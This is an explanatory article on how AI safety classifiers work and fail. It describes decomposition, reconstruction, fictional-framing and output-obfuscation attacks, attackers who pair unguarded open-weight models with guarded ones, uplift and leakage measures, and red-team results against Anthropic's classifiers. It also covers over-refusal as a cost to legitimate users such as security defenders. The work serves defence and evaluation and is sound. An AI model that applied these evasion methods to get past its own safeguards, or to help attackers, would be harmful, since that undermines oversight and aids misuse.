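# Defending safety classifiers against split requests, long or fictional framing, and attacks aided by a second model

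## What safety classifiers do and where they can fail

A safety classifier is an automated system, usually smaller than the AI model it guards, that flags or blocks harmful requests to the model or harmful answers from it. The classifiers that developers describe in most detail cover areas where one good answer could help someone do great damage, mainly weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. Developers add classifiers because a model's own refusals are unreliable. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content its safeguards should have blocked. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because someone who finds one doesn't have to start again with each new question.

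Attackers try to evade classifiers in three main ways. They split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, bury a request in long text or present it as fiction or research, or use a second model with weak or broken safeguards. Each approach violates a different assumption behind the classifier, so a defence that works against one can fail completely against another.

### Refusal training

After its initial training, a language model has broad abilities but no safety behaviour. Developers add this behaviour through further training, in which they give the model sample refusals to imitate, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or have another AI system grade its answers against written principles. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes these methods and their shared weakness, which is that they change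 the model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities, including dangerous knowledge, in place. A model that refuses a blunt request may answer it once someone rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in another context. Developers can patch each failure with more training, but too much of this causes over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests such as ordinary medical questions.

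Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data also makes a model less useful, because much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Data about pathogens supports vaccine research as well as weapons work, and a model trained without any of it would be a poor scientific assistant. Removal is also less thorough than it looks, because a model can work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains.

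### Input and output classifiers

Classifiers add a check from outside the model. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still generating it, so the service can stop it partway.

Developers build safety classifiers in several ways. The quickest is to prompt an ordinary language model to label text as harmful or harmless, but running a language model over every exchange is slow and expensive. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to develop but usually costs less to run. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds very little to the running cost, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

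*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Anthropic first writes rules, which it calls a constitution, that set out allowed and disallowed classes of content. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then generates many sample requests and answers for every class, including translated samples and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples and, to limit over-refusal, on a set of harmless queries from a contractor. When a new kind of attack appears, staff can revise the rules and generate new samples.

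Separate input and output classifiers can miss harmful exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduces an exchange classifier, which catches some of these by judging the answer together with the prompt.

### The blocking threshold

Many classifiers produce a score rather than a verdict. Write s(x) for the score of a request x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The service picks a threshold τ and blocks the request whenever s(x) ≥ τ. Two rates then describe the classifier at that threshold:

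- recall: the share of harmful requests that score τ or higher
- false-positive rate: the share of harmless requests that score τ or higher

Lowering the threshold τ never reduces recall or the false positive rate. Changing the threshold therefore cannot increase recall and reduce false positives at the same time, which requires a better classifier.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones in a day.

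| Threshold τ | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 300 more harmless ones, or 15 for each additional harmful one stopped. Lowering it again to 0.5 stops only 10 more harmful requests and blocks another 600 harmless ones, or 60 for each. At 0.5, about eleven of every twelve blocked requests are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones a thousand to one.

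Evaluators often start by choosing a false-positive rate they can tolerate. They then score a large pool of harmless requests and set τ so that only that share of the pool scores higher. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses this method. Using the same rate for each classifier makes them comparable. A recall figure is nearly useless without a false-positive rate, since a classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall.

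False positives also affect some users more than others. People who defend computer networks analyse malware, study exploits and scan their own systems for holes, and Campbell (2026) points out in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that their requests use the same tools and vocabulary as an attacker's. The average false-positive rate across all traffic can therefore be very low even when one profession finds the model barely usable. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, that extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Simpler questions can also trigger false positives. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to a weaker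 model.

How low a classifier's threshold can be set depends on what happens after it flags an exchange. If every flag leads to a refusal, false positives block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight first check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first check can then raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computation and the user never notices it. However, harmful requests that the first check misses never reach the stronger classifier.

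### Three assumptions that attacks break

A classifier that judges each request alone can miss a harmful task that is split over several requests. In a decomposition attack, the attacker sends requests that each look permissible and combines the answers elsewhere. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set three conditions for such an attack: the service refuses the task when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot complete it without the service, and the task divides into two or more requests that a classifier should allow when it judges each one alone. Honest users send the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a more accurate classifier of single requests does not help, and lowering the threshold for blocking mostly blocks honest users. The defence has to take earlier requests into account. A monitor that does this is called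 stateful, and one that uses only the current request is called stateless.

Attackers can make a request seem less harmful than it is by presenting it as fiction, as scholarship or as part of a long document. This works because a reader can't reliably tell purpose and context from the text. A novelist, a toxicologist and a poisoner could all type the same sentence, and any of them could add a false explanation. Giving weight to stated purposes lets liars through, but ignoring them blocks people who are telling the truth. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current refusal systems can make both errors, blocking harmless defensive work and allowing malicious requests when the sender obscures the intent. Long inputs are even harder to classify because the harmful part may be a tiny fraction of the text, and the sender has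 chosen everything around it.

A refusal leaves an attacker without AI help only if the attacker has no other model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model generates its answers. Anyone can download these open-weight models, then use and modify them outside the developer's control (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *Second Key Update*). Users can train the refusals away, and the UK government's AI Security Institute considers most safeguards largely infeasible once weights are public. An open-weight model may be too weak to complete a dangerous task alone, but it can do the parts that a guarded model would refuse, leaving the guarded model only work that looks innocent. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of protection against this attacker. A better one is misuse uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with the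 guarded model than with a weaker, unguarded one.

These families overlap in practice. In the setting that Sun and colleagues study, for instance, the attacker's local model does the splitting.

### Decomposition and reconstruction

Decomposition is easy to confuse with a reconstruction attack because both hide a harmful request by breaking it into pieces. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker spreads the pieces through one input and the guarded model reassembles them, whereas in decomposition the pieces are combined outside that model. This difference determines which defences can work.

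In a reconstruction attack, the guarded model puts the pieces of a split request together within a single exchange. Everything a defender needs is therefore on the service's own machines: the full input, the model's activations as it assembles the request, and the answer. Suitable defences examine more of that exchange by checking the whole input instead of separate passages, comparing the answer with the prompt, or probing the activations.

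In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into parts and combines the answers outside the service, perhaps in a file on their own computer. Each answer is acceptable on its own, and no single exchange contains the harmful whole. A defence therefore has to connect requests across a conversation, an account or several accounts. If the service cannot link the attacker's accounts, it may not be able to tell who is pooling the answers, even with a perfect record of the traffic.

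A defense that works against one of these attacks therefore won't necessarily work against the other. An exchange classifier could stop every reconstruction attack without stopping any decomposition attacks. A monitor that follows accounts for weeks adds little protection when an account's first message contains the whole attack.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Some protection is in place before any request arrives, because developers have filtered the training data and trained the model to refuse. From then on a request typically passes through these stages:

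1. Access controls determine who can use the model, and which version. A developer may verify identities, or reserve a less restricted version for vetted researchers.
2. An input classifier scores the request.
3. The model processes the request and either refuses or begins to answer. Activation probes operate during this step. Information about the account can also matter here: OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary for Astra that becomes more conservative for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.
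4. An output or exchange classifier scores the answer as it forms and can stop it midway.
5. A flag at any stage triggers a response. The service may run a more expensive check, withhold the answer, end the session or send the case to a human reviewer. Reviewers may handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and they have to read users' private text.
6. After the exchange, the developer can search stored logs for patterns that live checks missed and act against the people responsible. Longer storage helps this search and costs users privacy.

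Stateful monitoring can be done live or by searching logs later, but only live monitoring can block the response that would supply the last missing piece of a task.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three types. Access safeguards keep attackers out of the system, system safeguards stop attackers who have access from getting harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new jailbreaks appear.

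### Why developers accept imperfect classifiers

No available safety classifier is perfect. Anthropic states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate even as developers combine more safeguards.

An imperfect classifier can still be useful. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find when the classifiers are in use. A user who repeatedly triggers a classifier also gives the developer a reason to investigate. Watching for repeated triggers works best against universal jailbreaks, which usually take many attempts to develop, and works poorly against decomposition, where the attacker may never send a request that looks suspicious.

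The broader case for imperfect classifiers is that they can be layered with other defences, an approach called defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let harm through only where the holes line up. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests pass both. If they miss the same requests, 10% still pass, and the second layer adds only false positives. Karne warns that a model and its monitors can miss the same requests, so multiplying the layers' miss rates can badly overstate the protection.

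How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute advises developers to write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and their assumptions before gathering evidence that the safeguards work. A requirement that a model never answer a certain kind of question covers an attacker who has no other source of help, but not one who needs only a few innocent-looking answers to finish work begun on another model.

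## Attackers with a second model, and how to measure what they gain

An attacker with their own model needs less from a guarded one, which makes the attack harder to notice. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has a weak model that refuses nothing and who takes only the harmless-looking parts of a task to a strong, guarded model.

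### Why attackers combine models

An attacker can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, but open-weight models have historically trailed the best proprietary ones by at least six months on benchmarks. So the most capable model an attacker can use is usually not the one they can train to refuse nothing.

Even if open-weight models caught up, a guarded model could still be useful to an attacker. Its developer may run it much faster than the attacker can run an open-weight model. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the attacker's machine produces one token (a word or part of a word) per second and the developer's produces 100, so an hour on the service yields as many tokens as about four days on the attacker's own hardware. The developer may also have connected the model to tools or private data that the attacker lacks. Two models of similar overall strength can also be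 good at different things.

A person with some skill but no second model is in much the same position, because they can do the suspicious parts themselves. Brown and colleagues treat a weak model as a cheap but imperfect stand-in for such a person, and they cite real cases that fit. The man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, but not how to build a bomb. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models for cover letters and interview answers. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators split intrusions into requests that each looked plausible alone. People do split harmful tasks in practice, then, but these cases don't show how much the models helped.

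### Misuse uplift

To measure that help, an evaluator needs to know what the attacker could have done without the guarded model. For a set of harmful tasks T, Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when someone simply asks it.

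Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker completes 60 of 100 tasks using both models. If the weak model alone can complete 55 of them, the uplift is 5 percentage points. If it can complete only 10, the uplift is 50 points. The attack success rate is 60% in both cases, so reporting only that rate would hide the difference.

A benchmark can measure uplift only if its tasks have three properties:

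- Weak models fail them. If the attacker's own model can already do the task, the uplift is close to zero however badly the safeguards perform. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, an established set of harmful requests, most of the models that Brown and colleagues tested scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, including weak ones.
- Guarded models refuse them when asked directly. Otherwise the attacker has nothing to evade, and the test can't distinguish a good defence from no defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.
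- A strong model without safeguards can answer them. If no model can, a failed attack says nothing about the safeguards.

### How 4,800 questions became 50

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a benchmark with these properties. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, then filtered the results.

| Stage | Biology questions left |
| --- | --- |
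| GPT-4.1 writes the candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least 4 of 5 runs | 50 |

An appendix gives a different starting count of 7,500 candidates across three rounds. By either count, about 1% or fewer survived. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way, and it releases the questions only under controlled access.

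The difficulty filter, by far the strictest, removed roughly 95% of the questions the Claude models had refused, because the weak models answered them correctly at least twice in five runs. Luck explains some of this, since random guessing among four options would get at least two of five right about a third of the time. Even so, most of the refusals seem to have withheld little that a freely available model couldn't supply.

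The filters also affect the scores. Weak models do badly on the final questions partly because the team selected questions they got wrong, and the Claude models refuse them partly because the team selected questions they refused. The team didn't use GPT-5 to select questions, so its refusals are better evidence. The answer key could also contain errors, because it relies on agreement between three models, which could all agree on a wrong answer.

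The new benchmark's questions seem to test biology. Ten models that rarely refuse ranked in nearly the same order on it as on other biology tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. For WMDP's own biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

### Results by model

The team then attacked seven guarded models with four published jailbreak methods and two versions of decomposition. Each attack could call the guarded model at most twelve times per question. The attacker's own model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that does little better than guessing on these questions. The table shows the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each approach answered correctly.

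| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition (two versions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 and 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 and 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 and 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 and 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 and 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 and 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 and 82.0 |

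Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the table is evidence about how this kind of attack works but not about the risk from any current model.

Some models score far below the 25% expected from guessing, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A model that refuses a share ρ of the questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly scores (1 − ρ)a. GPT-5's score of 1.3% therefore reflects its refusals and is almost no evidence of how much biology it knows.

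The gap between kinds of attack was widest on GPT-5. The simplest jailbreak did no better than asking directly, the three stronger ones reached 13% to 19%, and decomposition reached 45% to 51%. If we take 25% as the weak model's baseline, decomposition gave the attacker an uplift of roughly 20 to 26 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 30% when it had to split the questions, answer the pieces and combine the results without help, so most of the uplift came from GPT-5's answers and not from the splitting.

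The safeguards resisted the split requests, with GPT-5 answering only 48% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%. The answered pieces still gave the attacker enough to answer many of the original questions.

Decomposition wasn't always the strongest attack. It roughly tied with the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a jailbreak did better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. A jailbreak that gets past weak safeguards lets the strong model reason about the whole question, whereas decomposition leaves the final reasoning to the weak model. Decomposition is most useful relative to jailbreaks where safeguards stop most of them, and its requests are also harder for a classifier to tell from harmless ones.

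Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, and a score near 50% has a sampling error of about seven points from the choice of questions alone. That error is too small to explain GPT-5's gap between 19% and 45%, but it could explain the gap between 45% and 51%. The uplift was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

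### Choosing the baseline

A 7-billion-parameter model is a generous choice of baseline, because attackers can get much better ones. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger open-weight models in the attacker's hands. These are some of the results, again as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
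| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

GPT-5 gave Qwen3-235B no uplift. Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 68%, higher than Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5's help, so an attacker who could run the larger model would have gained more by downloading it than by splitting questions for GPT-5. The 73% for Qwen3-235B may be inflated because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, but Qwen2.5-72B had no such advantage.

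The figures for Llama 3.1 405B show how a poor baseline can inflate uplift. Its uplift from GPT-5 is 37 points, but Brown and colleagues note that Llama scored low alone because it refused some of the questions. A real attacker could train those refusals away or choose another model. Measured against Qwen3-235B alone, Llama and GPT-5 together have a slightly negative uplift.

A defender should therefore measure uplift against the best model that an attacker could use without meeting safeguards, after removing any refusals from that model. The best baseline may even be another company's hosted model. o3-mini answered 78% of the questions when the team asked them directly, far more than anyone got from GPT-5 by decomposition with the small model. But a company can fix or withdraw a hosted model, whereas it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

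With this method, each release of a poorly guarded model lowers the measured uplift of all the others, so each developer can point to the rest as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A low uplift is good evidence that a safeguard currently adds little, but weaker evidence for removing it, since the next version of the guarded model may have much more knowledge than the baseline.

Attackers could still gain from using a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

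### Uplift in longer tasks

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of misuse, since real attackers want models to carry out tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces DecompBench, which tests agents, or models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Six of the agents completed at most 2.8% of the harmful tasks when given each task whole, but between 42.7% and 68.3% when given the same tasks in pieces.

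A weaker agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose only from 15.7% to 32.0%. If Qwen3-Coder-30B were the attacker's best model, using one of the other six on the split tasks would add roughly 11 to 36 points. The benchmark also included a fully compliant weak model, but a stronger model with its safeguards still did better than it.

Refusals caused most failures on whole tasks, but when the tasks were split into pieces, the agents refused only about 2% to 6% of the time, and nearly all the other failures came from lack of ability. A more capable model could therefore raise the attacker's success rate on tasks like these even if its safeguards stayed just as good, which is a reason to measure uplift again when the guarded model improves.

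### Information leakage over many answers

Misuse uplift counts completed tasks. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, how much the guarded model's answers change the attacker's beliefs.

A security adversary tries to force the model to produce one forbidden answer. Success is all or nothing, and anyone with the list of forbidden answers can check it by reading the output. Most jailbreak tests assume this kind of adversary. An inferential adversary wants harmful knowledge and doesn't mind which answers it comes from, so they gather information from many permitted answers and infer the rest. A model that never produces a forbidden answer is therefore safe from a security adversary but may still be very useful to an inferential one.

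For a harmful question with one correct answer, let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to that answer before using the guarded model, and p_after the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures the proportional growth in the attacker's belief. On its own, it would give a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same score as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p_after corrects for the fact that the attacker in the second case still has almost no idea of the answer. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 for the rise to 0.9 and about 0.02 for the rise to 0.009. When a question has several harmful answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them.

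Like uplift, this measure counts only what the guarded model adds to what the attacker already knew. It can also detect partial help, such as answers that leave the attacker much more confident but still not certain.

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition with small open-weight models as attackers and four much larger models as targets, each behind several input and output filters. They used 744 WMDP questions that at least one safety classifier would flag if asked directly, and allowed up to six exchanges per question. Decomposition leaked more information on average than an established jailbreak method, and set off the filters less often.

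One target had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%, and on a broad test of general knowledge from 82% to 76%. Decomposition still worked about as well against it. The team lacked the resources to tune the unlearning for this model, so better-tuned unlearning might be more effective.

Brown and colleagues object that WMDP is a poor proxy for misuse because strong models answer its questions directly, so an attacker has no reason to split them. Selecting flagged questions partly answers this objection, since the filters would have blocked those questions if asked directly. The results are therefore good evidence that filters on single exchanges let harmful information through, but weaker evidence of how much a real attacker would gain over asking some other model.

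### What it costs to limit leakage

A defender could in principle set a limit, ε, on how much any one answer may leak. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on what an attacker then learns from k answers:

total leakage ≤ kε + D

The term D accounts for dependence between the answers. It is zero if the model's answers are deterministic, or if they are independent given what the attacker already believes. In that case the limits add up, so an attacker who asks a hundred questions may learn a hundred times the limit for one answer. To keep the total below E, the service has to limit what each of the k answers reveals to E/k.

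They also describe a simple defence that meets such a limit. The service returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. It sets t to ε/L, where L is the most a single unprotected answer could leak, or to 1 if ε is larger than L. If the harmless reply is useless to honest users, those users also get only a share t of the value they would have had.

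As an invented example, suppose that L is 0.5, D is zero, and the service's target is to keep total leakage below 0.5.

| Questions the attacker may ask (k) | Limit per answer (ε) | Share of real answers (t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1% |

At a hundred questions, honest users would get one real answer in a hundred. A service could restrict the defence to a narrow area of dangerous knowledge, but legitimate researchers in that area would still lose just as many real answers. The calculation also requires a value for k, which a service can't be sure of if it can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

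Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on usefulness that applies to any defence with this guarantee, so even a more sophisticated method than random blanking would make answers less useful to some people. Honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely separate from the harmful knowledge, or if the answers point towards harmless conclusions. The limit might therefore keep a vaccine researcher from learning a great deal, though it wouldn't affect someone asking about medieval history.

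Operators of a live service couldn't apply the measure directly, because they can't know what an attacker believes. The mathematics is more useful for showing how limited a guarantee can be. If a classifier judges exchanges one at a time, the guarantee can only limit what an attacker gains from each answer, and it weakens with every further question. Practical defences come without this guarantee and are designed to make a long series of questions slow, expensive or noticeable.

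### Testing the fallback model

Some services don't refuse a flagged request and instead pass it to a weaker model, called a fallback. Claude Fable 5 usually passes requests to Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who trips the classifier then loses the strong model's help but keeps the fallback's, so the test has to include both. If r_fallback is the success rate of an attacker who gets only the fallback's answers, uplift divides into two parts:

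Δ = (r_attack − r_fallback) + (r_fallback − r_weak)

The first bracket is what the attacker gains by getting past the strong model's safeguards. The second is what they gain from the fallback compared with their own model, even if the classifier catches every request.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its tests of cyber capability. This conclusion covers only the first bracket. To measure the second, a tester would have to compare Opus 4.8 with the best unguarded model available.

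ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the test's markers of progress, against 40% for Opus 4.8. Someone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards could therefore score up to 38 percentage points higher than with the fallback. Anthropic's comparison includes no open-weight model, so the second bracket is unknown.

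Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, but only after 27 turns on average. In those turns, the strong model may do useful work that the attacker could keep or the fallback model could build on. Anthropic infers that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 and publishes no cyber capability scores for Fable 5. A direct test would let the strong model work until it is flagged, have the fallback continue from there, and score the finished result. It would also need tasks split into harmless-looking pieces, because ExploitBench's requests for exploits are explicit and give a classifier much more to detect.

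The gap can also grow between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the same argument with the same fallback. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 12.6 of ExploitBench's 16 markers, compared with 10.8 for Mythos 5 and 5.6 for Opus 4.8. Getting past the safeguards therefore became more valuable. Anthropic responded by keeping a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's classifiers, which it acknowledges will block some harmless work.

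Anthropic also bases some of its rules on the skill a request calls for rather than on its apparent intent. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people who maintain software, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. Such a rule can resist decomposition where other single-request rules fail, because an attacker who needs the blocked skill has to request it in at least one of the pieces, however innocent the stated purpose. The rule also restricts defenders who analyse compiled programs.

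### Automated red-teaming

Automated tools, including models with weak or broken safeguards, help attackers find weaknesses in guarded models. Developers can also automate red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on known harmful exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long agentic tasks because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

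To test for this threat, the red team needs its own capable, unguarded model. It should count an attack as successful when the combined output of the two models completes the harmful task, whether or not a classifier fired. A red team that looks only for forbidden answers is testing against a security adversary and will miss what an inferential adversary learns from permitted answers.

Developers often have versions of their strongest models without safety training. Such a version is useful for checking that a task is possible at all, but attackers don't have it, so using it as the weak model would make r_weak too high and the measured uplift too small. The baseline should be a model that attackers can get, and the red team should repeat the measurement whenever a better one becomes available to them.

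## Checking each answer together with its prompt

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous answers even when an attacker disguises the request. The first version, from 2025, checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own, so the version Anthropic described in January 2026 checks them together. It also uses much less compute, because only exchanges flagged by a lightweight first check go through a more intensive one.

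### How the 2025 version worked

Anthropic generated training samples from its written rules using a helpful-only model, which was not trained to refuse, and had another model remove any refusals. The helpful-only model also wrote new jailbreaks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations.

The input classifier classified the whole prompt once. The answer appeared on the user's screen as it was being written, so the output classifier estimated after every token how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. The service cut the answer off once that estimate passed a threshold.

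Training the output classifier was awkward because each answer had only one label, harmful or harmless, while the classifier made an estimate at every token. Write q_t for its estimate after t tokens. Anthropic trained the following quantity to match the label:

p_t = (1 − ω) × q_t + ω × max(q_1, …, q_t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Every estimate has to match the label by itself at first, but by the end only the highest estimate so far does. This running maximum fits the way the service uses the classifier, since the service can't undo a decision to stop an answer. Anthropic phased it in because it gives the classifier only one token at a time to learn from, which can make training unstable.

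Anthropic also had to set a threshold for each of the two classifiers. It tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. It measured false positives on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal.

### Tests of the 2025 version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. About 183 people actively participated. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

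None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail, but none answered more than five with full detail. In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants had exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through sheer volume.

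To see what each safeguard contributed, Anthropic replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations.

| Safeguards in use | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model has a low rate here, probably because so many participants changed the meaning of the questions. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Most of the improvement came from the input classifier.

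A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical enough to deploy. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to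 find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because of the kind of attacker it has in mind. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only some of the time would then fail at some point. Anthropic's 2025 paper gives the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on its most successful red-teamer. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

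That calculation overstates the protection, because an attacker can retry a question that failed, and a partial answer may be enough for some steps. Someone with relevant skills or a capable second model also needs fewer answers. Anthropic says it is less confident in its safeguards if short interactions can give attackers substantial help.

### Two weaknesses

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. One was that the input classifier could miss reconstruction attacks, in which no single passage states the request outright.

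The other vulnerability was to output obfuscation, in which the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer as something harmless. Anyone can decode some of these disguises, but others make sense only when read with the prompt, which the output classifier didn't receive. Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a disguise, so an attacker had to hide those instructions too.

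These attacks also make the model less capable. Anthropic measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, using two attacks that each scattered the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

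A jailbreak can therefore get past every classifier and still be of little use to an attacker. A strong model that a jailbreak has reduced to near guessing may help less than a free model would, so a test of misuse uplift should score the answers the jailbroken model actually gives. But one of the two attacks preserved much more of the model's ability than the other, so attackers can probably find others that preserve even more.

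### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's solution was to replace the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would.
2. If the prompt passes, the guarded model begins to answer.
3. After each small batch of tokens, the classifier scores the answer so far in the context of the prompt and the rest of the conversation.
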